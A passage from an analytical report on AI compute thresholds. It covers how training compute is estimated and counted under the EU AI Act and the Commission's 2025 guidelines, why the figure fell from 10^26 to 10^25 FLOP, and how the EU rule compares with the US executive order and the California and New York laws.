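| Estimated training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Presumption applies | No | Yes |
| Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | about 24 trillion | about 4.1 trillion |

The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all the difference in compute comes from their size. The larger model crosses the threshold about a quarter of the way through its training. The developer of the smaller one could bring it over the threshold by training it on about 9 trillion more tokens.

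In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recommends this formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many developers build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with all the parameters and 3.6 × 10^24 with the active ones. The lower figure is closer to the work the computer does. For such models, a provider can estimate compute by multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

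A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves on average. The Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second, so 16,000 of these chips running for 70 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total as for the larger model in the table. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

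The hardware method works for any type of model but depends on an accurate figure for utilisation. At 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the same chips would perform about 4.8 × 10^25 operations. An external study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares the two approaches and calls for standardised methods. It also examines how a regulator could verify the training runs that companies declare and detect undeclared ones.

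The Commission counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers are. A provider therefore can't reduce its total by using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This leaves some doubt near the threshold, since a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

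### What "cumulative" added

In its draft of 28 November 2023, the presidency of the Council of the European Union based the presumption on "the amount of compute used for its training". The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December changed this to the "cumulative amount of compute", and the final Act kept the word "cumulative".

Developers usually pre-train a model in a long run on a very large body of data, then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected set. A provider could have argued that the November wording covered only pre-training, but that argument is much harder to make under the December wording.

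Recital 111 supports adding up the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", and lists pre-training, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning as examples. Suppose a developer uses 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 5 × 10^23 to generate data and 6 × 10^23 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold even though no single stage reaches it.

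Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no research basis for a threshold on total compute. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so requiring a new count each time would be a heavy burden.

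But Heim and Koessler also report that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. When the later stages use little compute, including them rarely changes a model's classification. If developers come to use a lot of compute on them, leaving them out would miss much of what makes a model capable. The EU's wording therefore seems better, provided the law does not require every company that adapts a model to recount its compute. The Commission's guidelines largely remove that burden.

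### What counts under the 2025 guidelines

The Act does not list everything that counts toward cumulative compute. The European Commission's general rule, set out in its guidelines with examples, is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
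| Generating artificial data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
| Training existing models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only by teaching the developers something | No |
| Training a "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent's output | No |
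| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during fine-tuning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A developer that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, none of that compute counts. The distinction is reasonable in principle, though outsiders may find it hard to check.

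Merging two models can produce one that is over the threshold with little new training. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model starts with a training compute total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generates 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a new model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the data requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so it takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the new model on the data takes about 10^23 more. The official total is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, although the new model has benefited from a parent whose training compute was far above the threshold.

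The Commission's position on training after release is less clear. Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, but under the guidelines a provider must monitor its compute throughout the model's "entire lifecycle", which continues after release. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so a model released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider later used another 3 × 10^24 on updates. A provider could cite the recital against this reading, but the Commission's reading is more practical, because otherwise a developer could release a model early and do much of the training afterwards without it counting towards the threshold.

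### When another company modifies a model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

That is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger model in the worked example and about 2.1 × 10^24 for the smaller one. The Commission ties the test to the original model because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. In 2025 it expected few modifications to meet the test but thought the number might grow.

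A company that doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the stricter tier, and about 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. The substitute can be much stricter than the ordinary test. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the larger model uses less than a third of that model's true total, but more than the substitute figure. It could become a provider because the original developer kept the total secret.

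If the original model was in the stricter tier and the modification passes the test, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the tier's duties for that model.

The test leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not normally the model's provider. The original developer used less than 10^25 itself, so apparently neither has to notify the Commission.

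Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that someone else could train an open model further and push its total training compute past a threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. The Act instead exempts open-source models below the threshold from some of its basic duties.

### The separate figure of 10^23

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's rough test for whether a model is general-purpose combines a much lower compute threshold, 10^23 FLOP, with the kinds of output the model can generate. ESM3 appears to fail this test.

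This indicator has less legal force than the presumption because it comes from the guidelines and not the Act. It is also easier to overcome. A model that transcribes speech and does little else is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

The Commission also counts compute more narrowly for the lower figure, including only the operations that directly update the parameters and leaving out the generation of synthetic data. A provider may therefore need two compute totals for the same model, one for each figure.

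In spring 2025 the Commission consulted on a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission explains that it had based the earlier figure partly on models that universities and non-profit groups trained purely for research, and that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

It chose the final figure by looking at eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, the size that recital 98 associates with generality. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the lowest total has the most parameters of the eight, 3.8 billion, but falls below the indicator because it trained on comparatively little text. A rule based on size alone would include it.

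### Notice to the Commission

The two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin as soon as a provider learns that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP. For a developer that plans its training in advance, this is considerably earlier than under the November draft, which required notice only after the model had crossed the threshold.

The guidelines ask providers to estimate cumulative training compute before they begin the large pre-training run. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training began. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would not have to notify the Commission, but would have to keep checking its total in case its plans changed.

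In the notification, providers must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how they calculated it, including any approximations. They submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Early notice gives the Commission time to ask questions before a model is released. It also gives the developer a reason to protect the model during training. Heim and Koessler considered this one of the advantages of compute, since strong security during a large training run makes theft of the model less likely.

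The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine breaches until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### Rebuttal and the Commission's answer

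A provider seeking an exception can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. It can also concede the capabilities and give another reason why the model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason.

To rebut the presumption about capabilities, a provider must meet a high standard, with arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A few disappointing benchmark results would probably not be enough for a model with five times the threshold compute, because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a specialised or inefficiently trained model only slightly above the threshold would have a better chance.

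If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material. The Commission must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

The provider must comply with the extra duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the tier, so a provider can't delay compliance by filing a weak objection. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider, which may have done much of the work by then.

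A provider that receives an exemption must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was seriously incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the criteria in Annex XIII.

The November draft already required the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, a requirement now in Article 52. By early December 2026, however, there was no reliable evidence that the Commission had published it. Outsiders therefore could not check which models providers had notified, or tell from the list whether any provider had rebutted the presumption.

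The AI Office distinguishes between providers in practice. Mätzler reports that the Office's August 2026 requests for information included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models about the stricter tier's duties. The Office must therefore have had a working view of which companies belonged in that tier, even without a public list.

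## Why the figure moved from 10^26 to 10^25

The figure determines which companies have to notify the Commission. It was 10^26 FLOP in the presidency's note of 28 November 2023 and 10^25 in the compromise text dated 6 December, and it has not changed since. Within days of that text, the Commission explained why it considered 10^25 suitable, but the negotiators do not appear to have explained publicly why they lowered it from 10^26.

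### The two texts

The presidency of the Council of the European Union wrote its figure as "10~26", with a tilde instead of the usual caret. By 6 December, the only changes to the sentence containing it were the figure itself and the word "cumulative".

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December also dropped the business-user route and required model evaluation only in the stricter tier. Both changes affect what lowering the figure achieved. The table shows how the two texts apply to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, using an outside estimate that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

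| Rule | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption based on compute | Does not cover GPT-4 | Covers GPT-4 |
| Business users | GPT-4 enters the stricter tier if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No automatic effect |
| Model evaluation | OpenAI must evaluate GPT-4, as every provider must evaluate its models | OpenAI must evaluate GPT-4 because it is in the stricter tier |

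If the negotiators had made the other two changes but kept 10^26, no presumption would have covered GPT-4, and OpenAI would have had no clear duty to evaluate it. GPT-4 could still have met the definition of high-impact capabilities, as one of the most advanced models at the time, but there was no agreed test for that.

Limiting evaluation to the stricter tier had some outside support. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, proposed two tiers, with only disclosure duties for models in the lower one. The centre argued that disclosure would cost companies very little.

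If somebody lowered the presidency's figure, it probably happened between 1 and 6 December. The ambassadors approved the presidency's revised mandate on 1 December, based on a text that contained 10^26. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters that a compromise document was circulating among lawmakers on the morning of Thursday, 7 December. The Euractiv report that Open Future relayed that day gave the figure as 10^25.

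Alternatively, the Commission may have favoured 10^25 throughout, while the presidency wrote 10^26 into its own note. In that case, the negotiators chose one draft over the other, and nobody edited the presidency's figure. The 6 December text built on a Commission draft, and the Commission had already relied on compute in its proposal of 19 November, though press summaries of that proposal include no number. Kutterer writes that the Commission guided the final agreement, alongside the presidency's proposals, which is compatible with either account.

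The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the AI policy group wrote shortly before the last trilogue, describes a debate over thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Kutterer gives the same range but cites the memo, so there is only one source. If the range is right, the presidency's November figure was the most lenient option and 10^25 was still near the lenient end.

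### What each figure caught in December 2023

The Future Society counted ten private-sector models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Two of them were above 10^25, and none reached 10^26. One of the two was GPT-4. The group marked the other, a model from the American start-up Inflection, as still to be confirmed.

Others drew up slightly different lists of the models that met the threshold. In *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, published by Bloomberg on 9 December, Deutsch (2023) reported that experts said only GPT-4 would automatically meet it. The Commission named GPT-4 and "likely Google DeepMind's Gemini" in its questions and answers of 11 December, reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

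| Model or developer | Evidence in December 2023 | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Gemini (Google) | The Commission thought it likely to exceed 10^25 | Likely | Not established |
| Inflection's largest model | Listed above 10^25, subject to confirmation | Possibly | No |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Bloomberg's experts named only GPT-4 | No | No |
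| Largest models of Anthropic, Baidu and Microsoft | Listed between 10^24 and 10^25 | No | No |
| Mistral, Aleph Alpha and other European developers | None listed above 10^24 | No | No |

The 10^25 threshold covered between one and three models, while 10^26 would have covered none that anyone had identified. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute came from outside OpenAI, but it does not have to be precise to support this conclusion. GPT-4's true total would have to be less than half the estimate to fall below 10^25, and almost five times the estimate to reach 10^26.

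Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models, also placed the leading models at about 10^25 FLOP in a slightly later count. It found only a few models at or above that level at the end of March 2024, while developers had released more than 40 models above 10^23 in 2023 alone.

A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered some models by August 2025, when the extra duties began to apply. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs would pass 10^26 a little over a year after reaching GPT-4's level. In October the presidency had wanted a threshold that matched the strongest models expected in 2024 or 2025, and 10^26 suited that aim quite well. It poorly suited anyone who wanted the law to cover the models already in use.

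The Future Society also estimated what a company would have to invest to build a model at each level. Its totals are far higher than the rental costs that Heim and Koessler's rate implies, because it assumed that developers buy their chips and added other hardware, energy and a year's salaries. It estimated compliance costs under the Parliament's June rules, which it chose as the most burdensome under consideration.

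| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | about €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 | about €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | about €2 billion | 0.07% |

A group campaigning for stricter rules estimated that compliance at 10^25 FLOP would cost slightly less than €1 million. That would cover five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months, an external evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The group described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope, but even five times that cost would be only about 2% of the investment. Cost was therefore a weak reason to insist on 10^26, at least for the companies that the lower figure affected at the time.

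### The Commission's explanation

The Commission explained the figure in its questions and answers of 11 December, writing that 10^25 captured the "currently most advanced" general-purpose models. It added that people did not yet understand the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough, and that these models could pose systemic risks, so it was reasonable to place extra obligations on their providers.

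This is the only documented official reason for the figure, and only its first part helps to explain the change. The presidency already shared the concern about poorly understood models when its threshold was 10^26. If the aim was to cover the leading models of the day, GPT-4 and its closest rivals, 10^26 was too high and 10^25 was low enough.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 also brought the presumption into line with the Act's November definition of high-impact capabilities. GPT-4 met that definition almost automatically because it was one of the most advanced models, but the presidency's presumption at 10^26 did not cover it. The presidency may have chosen 10^26 with its more demanding October description in mind. The drafters may have lowered the threshold to fix this mismatch, but that is an inference, because neither the Commission nor the negotiators mentioned it.

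The Commission was more guarded at a press briefing the same day. According to TechCrunch, an official said the figure was meant to capture the current frontier models but would not confirm that it covered GPT-4 or Gemini. The Commission said legislators had not considered during the trilogue whether it would apply to particular models and had not written the rules with particular companies in mind. Providers would have to calculate their models' training compute themselves. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* concluded from the briefing that it was completely unclear whom the stricter rules were for.

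These statements are hard to reconcile with the written answers, which name two models. The official may reasonably have wanted to avoid announcing a legal classification before any company had reported its compute. But the same official said that the most modern models were at about this level, according to the scientific literature. In December 2023 the literature included very few such models, and GPT-4 was the best known. Whoever chose the figure from published estimates must have known that it would cover GPT-4, even if nobody discussed the model by name in the negotiations.

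In the written answers, the Commission called FLOP a "first proxy" for capability and said that the initial threshold of 10^25 could move "upwards or downwards" if objective measurement of capabilities improved or if the compute needed to reach a given level of performance changed. The official at the briefing added that the new AI Office would develop other benchmarks to use alongside the threshold.

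The experts who chaired the drafting of the code have since publicly suggested a return to the presidency's number, 10^26, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to any change as of April 2026.

### The Parliament and GPT-4

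The Parliament's June 2023 text placed duties on every foundation model, so it covered GPT-4 without a threshold. When the Parliament accepted two tiers, it risked losing the stronger duties for the models that had prompted the debate. A presumption set at 10^26 FLOP would have applied to no known model when the negotiators announced their agreement.

Two people from the Parliament's side describe how important those models were to them in *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Lin, 2024), a collection of five accounts from policymakers and lawyers. Peter Ide-Kostic, an official who worked on the file, calls the impact of ChatGPT the main reason for regulating highly capable general-purpose models. Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two chief negotiators, recalls that members had already decided on special rules for foundation models about a month before ChatGPT appeared.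 Its arrival then showed them that the rules were worth having and helped them work out the details.

Tudorache also says that the AI Office will have to be ready for "the likes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude" and everything else that passes the threshold. This is good evidence of which models he expected the tier to cover, but weaker evidence of what he had calculated in December 2023. At that time The Future Society listed Anthropic, Claude's developer, only below 10^25, and Tudorache, speaking in 2024, may have had newer models in mind.

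He does not explain why the negotiators chose 10^25 or say that the Parliament asked for it. The Parliament's wish to regulate models like GPT-4 is documented, but its responsibility for the lower figure is an inference. The inference is fairly strong because the Parliament had the clearest reason to object to an empty tier, but the Commission had a similar reason because it was about to regulate that tier.

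Tudorache was not strongly attached to FLOP as a measure. He says that the criteria are deliberately flexible and that FLOP "might be totally irrelevant in one year's time" if developers use computing infrastructure differently. Given that view, he probably cared more about whether the first threshold covered the right companies than about whether the number would last.

### A trade for the user route, or a midpoint

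The presidency may have given up its business-user threshold and accepted a lower compute threshold in return, so that the most prominent models stayed in the tier. The text that introduced 10^25 also dropped the business-user route, which is consistent with such an exchange, as is the effect on GPT-4.

No negotiator has described such a deal, though, and a lower compute threshold is a poor substitute for the user threshold, because it does not cover the popular models of modest ability that the user threshold would have covered. The Parliament also had little reason to demand compensation for losing the user threshold, since it was the presidency's idea and the co-rapporteurs had left user numbers out of their own list of criteria in November.

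The change in who had to evaluate models is a more convincing explanation. Once only the stricter tier had this duty, the compute threshold determined which companies clearly had to do it, so anyone who wanted the leading models evaluated had a stronger reason to lower the figure. This too is an inference from the order of the drafts, but it would explain why the threshold fell just as the lower tier's duties were reduced.

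The negotiators may also have compromised on a middle figure. The presidency had proposed 10^26. Bas had recommended 10^24 in October, and The Future Society urged stricter binding rules starting at that same level in December. In powers of ten, 10^25 is halfway between the two figures. No public evidence shows that the Parliament formally proposed 10^24, so the midpoint may be a coincidence.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

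France and Germany had resisted rules for foundation models partly to protect their own developers. Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, interviewed Luca Bertuzzi, who had covered the negotiations for Euractiv. Bertuzzi said that a Mistral co-founder who had been a French state secretary had direct access to President Macron and had shaped the French position. He called this the most powerful lobbying a company could have. Big technology companies, by contrast, had such a poor reputation in Brussels that their lobbying tended to unite politicians against them.

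The lower figure suited this political situation because the governments could accept it without placing any European model in the stricter tier. Every company that anyone had named as having a model above 10^25 FLOP was American, and The Future Society listed no European provider even above 10^24.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha fell below both thresholds, and by a much wider margin at 10^26. A wish to protect them therefore cannot explain why anyone preferred 10^25, though it may explain why the governments tolerated it. It might also help to explain why the figure did not fall further. At 10^24, the tier would have included Anthropic, Baidu and Microsoft and still no European company, but the best European developers would have been closer to the threshold.

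The protection was also temporary. If a developer's largest model used just under 10^24 FLOP in December 2023 and its training compute then grew at the usual rate of fourfold a year, the developer would have reached 10^25 FLOP in about August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

According to Deutsch, Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who negotiated for the Council, said early on 9 December that Mistral would probably not have to meet the rules for general-purpose models for now. Her reason was that the company was still in the research and development phase, and she did not mention the compute threshold. The research exemption covers only work before release, so her reason would have held only until Mistral put a model on the market. The concern for European developers is well reported, but its influence on the choice of 10^25 is an inference.

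### The American figure

The presidency's 10^26 matched both the figure in the US executive order of 30 October 2023 and the example Anderljung and colleagues had given in July. The presidency did not say where it got the number, but either would have been an obvious source. Kutterer traces the idea of an exact threshold to Anderljung and colleagues' paper and notes that it is unclear how the EU's lower figure relates to the dangerous capabilities they had in mind.

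Moving to 10^25 a week later made the EU rule stricter than the American one, but there is no direct evidence that the negotiators wanted to set themselves apart. Tudorache's account in Lin suggests the opposite. He says the Parliament wanted its definitions to match those used in the United States and those of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its negotiators spoke to the American standards agency NIST and kept members of Congress informed. Tudorache also believes these contacts helped the White House prepare its executive order, and he sees many similar approaches in the two texts.

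He was speaking about definitions and general approach, so his account makes a deliberate departure from the US compute figure unlikely but does not rule it out. The negotiators valued agreement with Washington, yet they gave up a number that the two sides could have shared. They more likely did so to cover GPT-4 than to differ from the US.

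## How the EU figure compares with the US executive order's 10^26

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six days after the fourth trilogue. As a presidential instruction to federal agencies, it needed no vote in Congress. Its rules on AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports.

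### The order's thresholds

The order, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, applied the reporting duties at these levels:

| Subject | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with very fast networking |

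These figures were all to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was then to update the conditions regularly.

The order's biological threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one. The largest version of the protein model ESM3, at about 10^24 FLOP, exceeds that threshold but is only about a tenth of the AI Act's 10^25.

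The cluster threshold applied to the capacity to train large models. A cluster at that threshold would need about 100,000 H100 chips, at the speed the European Commission assumes for them. Running at 40% of its rated speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^25 in about three. The government would learn who had the capacity to train a model above the general threshold in a month, whether or not they had announced one. The AI Act has no equivalent threshold for computing clusters.

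A developer above the model threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or attack. It also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests. Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on such tests, the developer had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, or self-replication.

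Several of these dangers reappear in the recital that the EU negotiators drafted in December. The order also defines a floating-point operation in the same words that the AI Act later used. The EU drafters very probably consulted the order, which makes it more likely that the presidency's 10^26 also came from it.

### How Commerce applied the figure

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for models in general and left biological models to a separate survey.

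Companies would report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. It wrote that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to reach the threshold as the technology advanced, but thought updates to the technical conditions might limit the increase.

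### The two rules point by point

| | Executive Order 14110 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Operations counted | Integer and floating-point | Floating-point |
| Training stages counted | Unclear for fine-tuning | All stages that add to the model's capabilities |
| When the duty begins | When a company develops a model or shows an intent to | Notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold |
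| What it requires | Reports to the government | Notice, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Rebuttal | No procedure | The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Models below the threshold | No procedure for adding a single model | The Commission can designate one |
| Who can change the figure | The Commerce Department | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
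| Models above it in December 2023 | None known | GPT-4, and perhaps two others |

The difference over integer operations has had little practical effect so far, because developers mostly train with floating-point numbers. Fine-tuning matters more, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order did not make clear whether it counted toward the threshold. They recommended including fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the level at which they found a measurable gain in a language model's performance. The bureau's proposal referred to a single "training run" above 10^26, so a company might have argued that it did not have to add separate runs together. The AI Act largely avoids this problem by counting cumulative compute.

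The US order covered planned models from the start, and the EU rules may also require a provider that plans its compute to give notice before training begins.

The duties differ far more. The AI Act requires testing and security measures, whereas the order asked for test results and a description of security measures without expressly requiring either the tests or the measures. A company that had done little would have had to admit it to the government, which is an incentive to do more but not a safety standard. Heim and Koessler describe the order more broadly in their introduction, writing that it required companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights.

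The order had less need for a rebuttal procedure than the AI Act, because a company that reported unnecessarily lost some time and confidentiality but did not have to change its model. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required high performance, or the potential to reach it easily, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But while the interim figures applied, the reporting duty covered "any model" above them. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, and the European Commission later took the same view under the AI Act.

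### Planned models and released models

The main difference is what each government wanted to find out or control. The American figure lay above every known model, but it still gave officials advance notice of the next generation because companies had to report their plans.

The EU figure covered models that people were already using, and the stricter tier's duties to evaluate a model and report incidents are most useful once a model exists. A light requirement to report plans can sensibly start at a different level of compute from a demanding requirement to manage risks, so the different thresholds do not show that the two governments disagreed about how dangerous a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was.

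Taken together, the two rules put the lighter duty at the higher threshold, with the US order requiring reports at ten times the compute at which the EU Act required risk management. One might expect the reverse, since reporting is less burdensome than risk management. Heim and Koessler's argument that compute should act as an initial filter also supports starting with the lighter duty. But this criticism applies only to the combination, and nobody designed the two rules as one system.

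### The factor of ten in money

Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what it would cost to reach each figure. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed that an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on low-precision numbers, that developers achieve 40% of that speed, and that a chip rents for $2 an hour. The calculation for 10^26 is:

- operations per chip-hour: 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18
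- chip-hours: 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = about 34.7 million
- cost: 34.7 million × $2 = about $69 million

He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs. For 10^25 FLOP, every total is a tenth as large. The last row of the table repeats his calculation with the European Commission's figure for the H100's speed, which is lower because it is for higher-precision arithmetic.

| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
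|---|---|---|
| H100, low precision | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| The same, with Clark's allowance for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Older A100 chips at 60% of rated speed and $0.80 an hour, no allowance | $11.9 million | $119 million |
| H100 at the Commission's speed, no allowance | $14 million | $140 million |

Training a model therefore costs roughly $10 million at the EU's threshold of 10^25 and $100 million at the US order's 10^26. Clark expected the EU threshold to catch far more companies than EU regulators anticipated. The dollar figures are rental costs for one successful model. A statement quoted in a California Legislature analysis put spending by companies training models at 10^26 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

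### The factor of ten in time

If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to rise from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP (log 10 ÷ log 4 is about 1.66 years). GPT-4 was already above 10^25 when it was released in March 2023, so 13 to 14 months of such growth would have produced a model above 10^26 in about May 2024. But at the end of 2024, about seven months later, Pistillo and Villalobos still found no known model above 10^26, against around 20 above 10^25. Developers often keep their totals secret, so one may have crossed unnoticed.

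### From the order to state law

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August, so no developer had to comply with both rules at once.

The US still had a rule using 10^25 after the order was revoked. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury rule, in effect from 2 January 2025, on American investment in Chinese technology companies. It prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and requires notice of others involving systems above 10^23. There is reason to set a lower threshold for keeping American money out of advanced Chinese AI than for giving warning of future models.

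American legislators, however, kept using 10^26 in rules on developers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. An earlier draft had also covered models likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, which would have accounted for improvements in algorithms. The legislature dropped that test before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

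Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, whereas the order had left this open. The law applies to a developer once it has started training such a model.

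All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The AI Act's stricter tier has no revenue condition.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and also covered models distilled from such a model. On Clark's basic estimate, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending that much, and that figure would have risen as prices fell. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, dropped both the cost condition and the coverage of distilled models. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier model as California does, and the law firm Davis Polk calls the thresholds identical. The law takes effect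 on 1 January 2027.

### Federal bills in 2026

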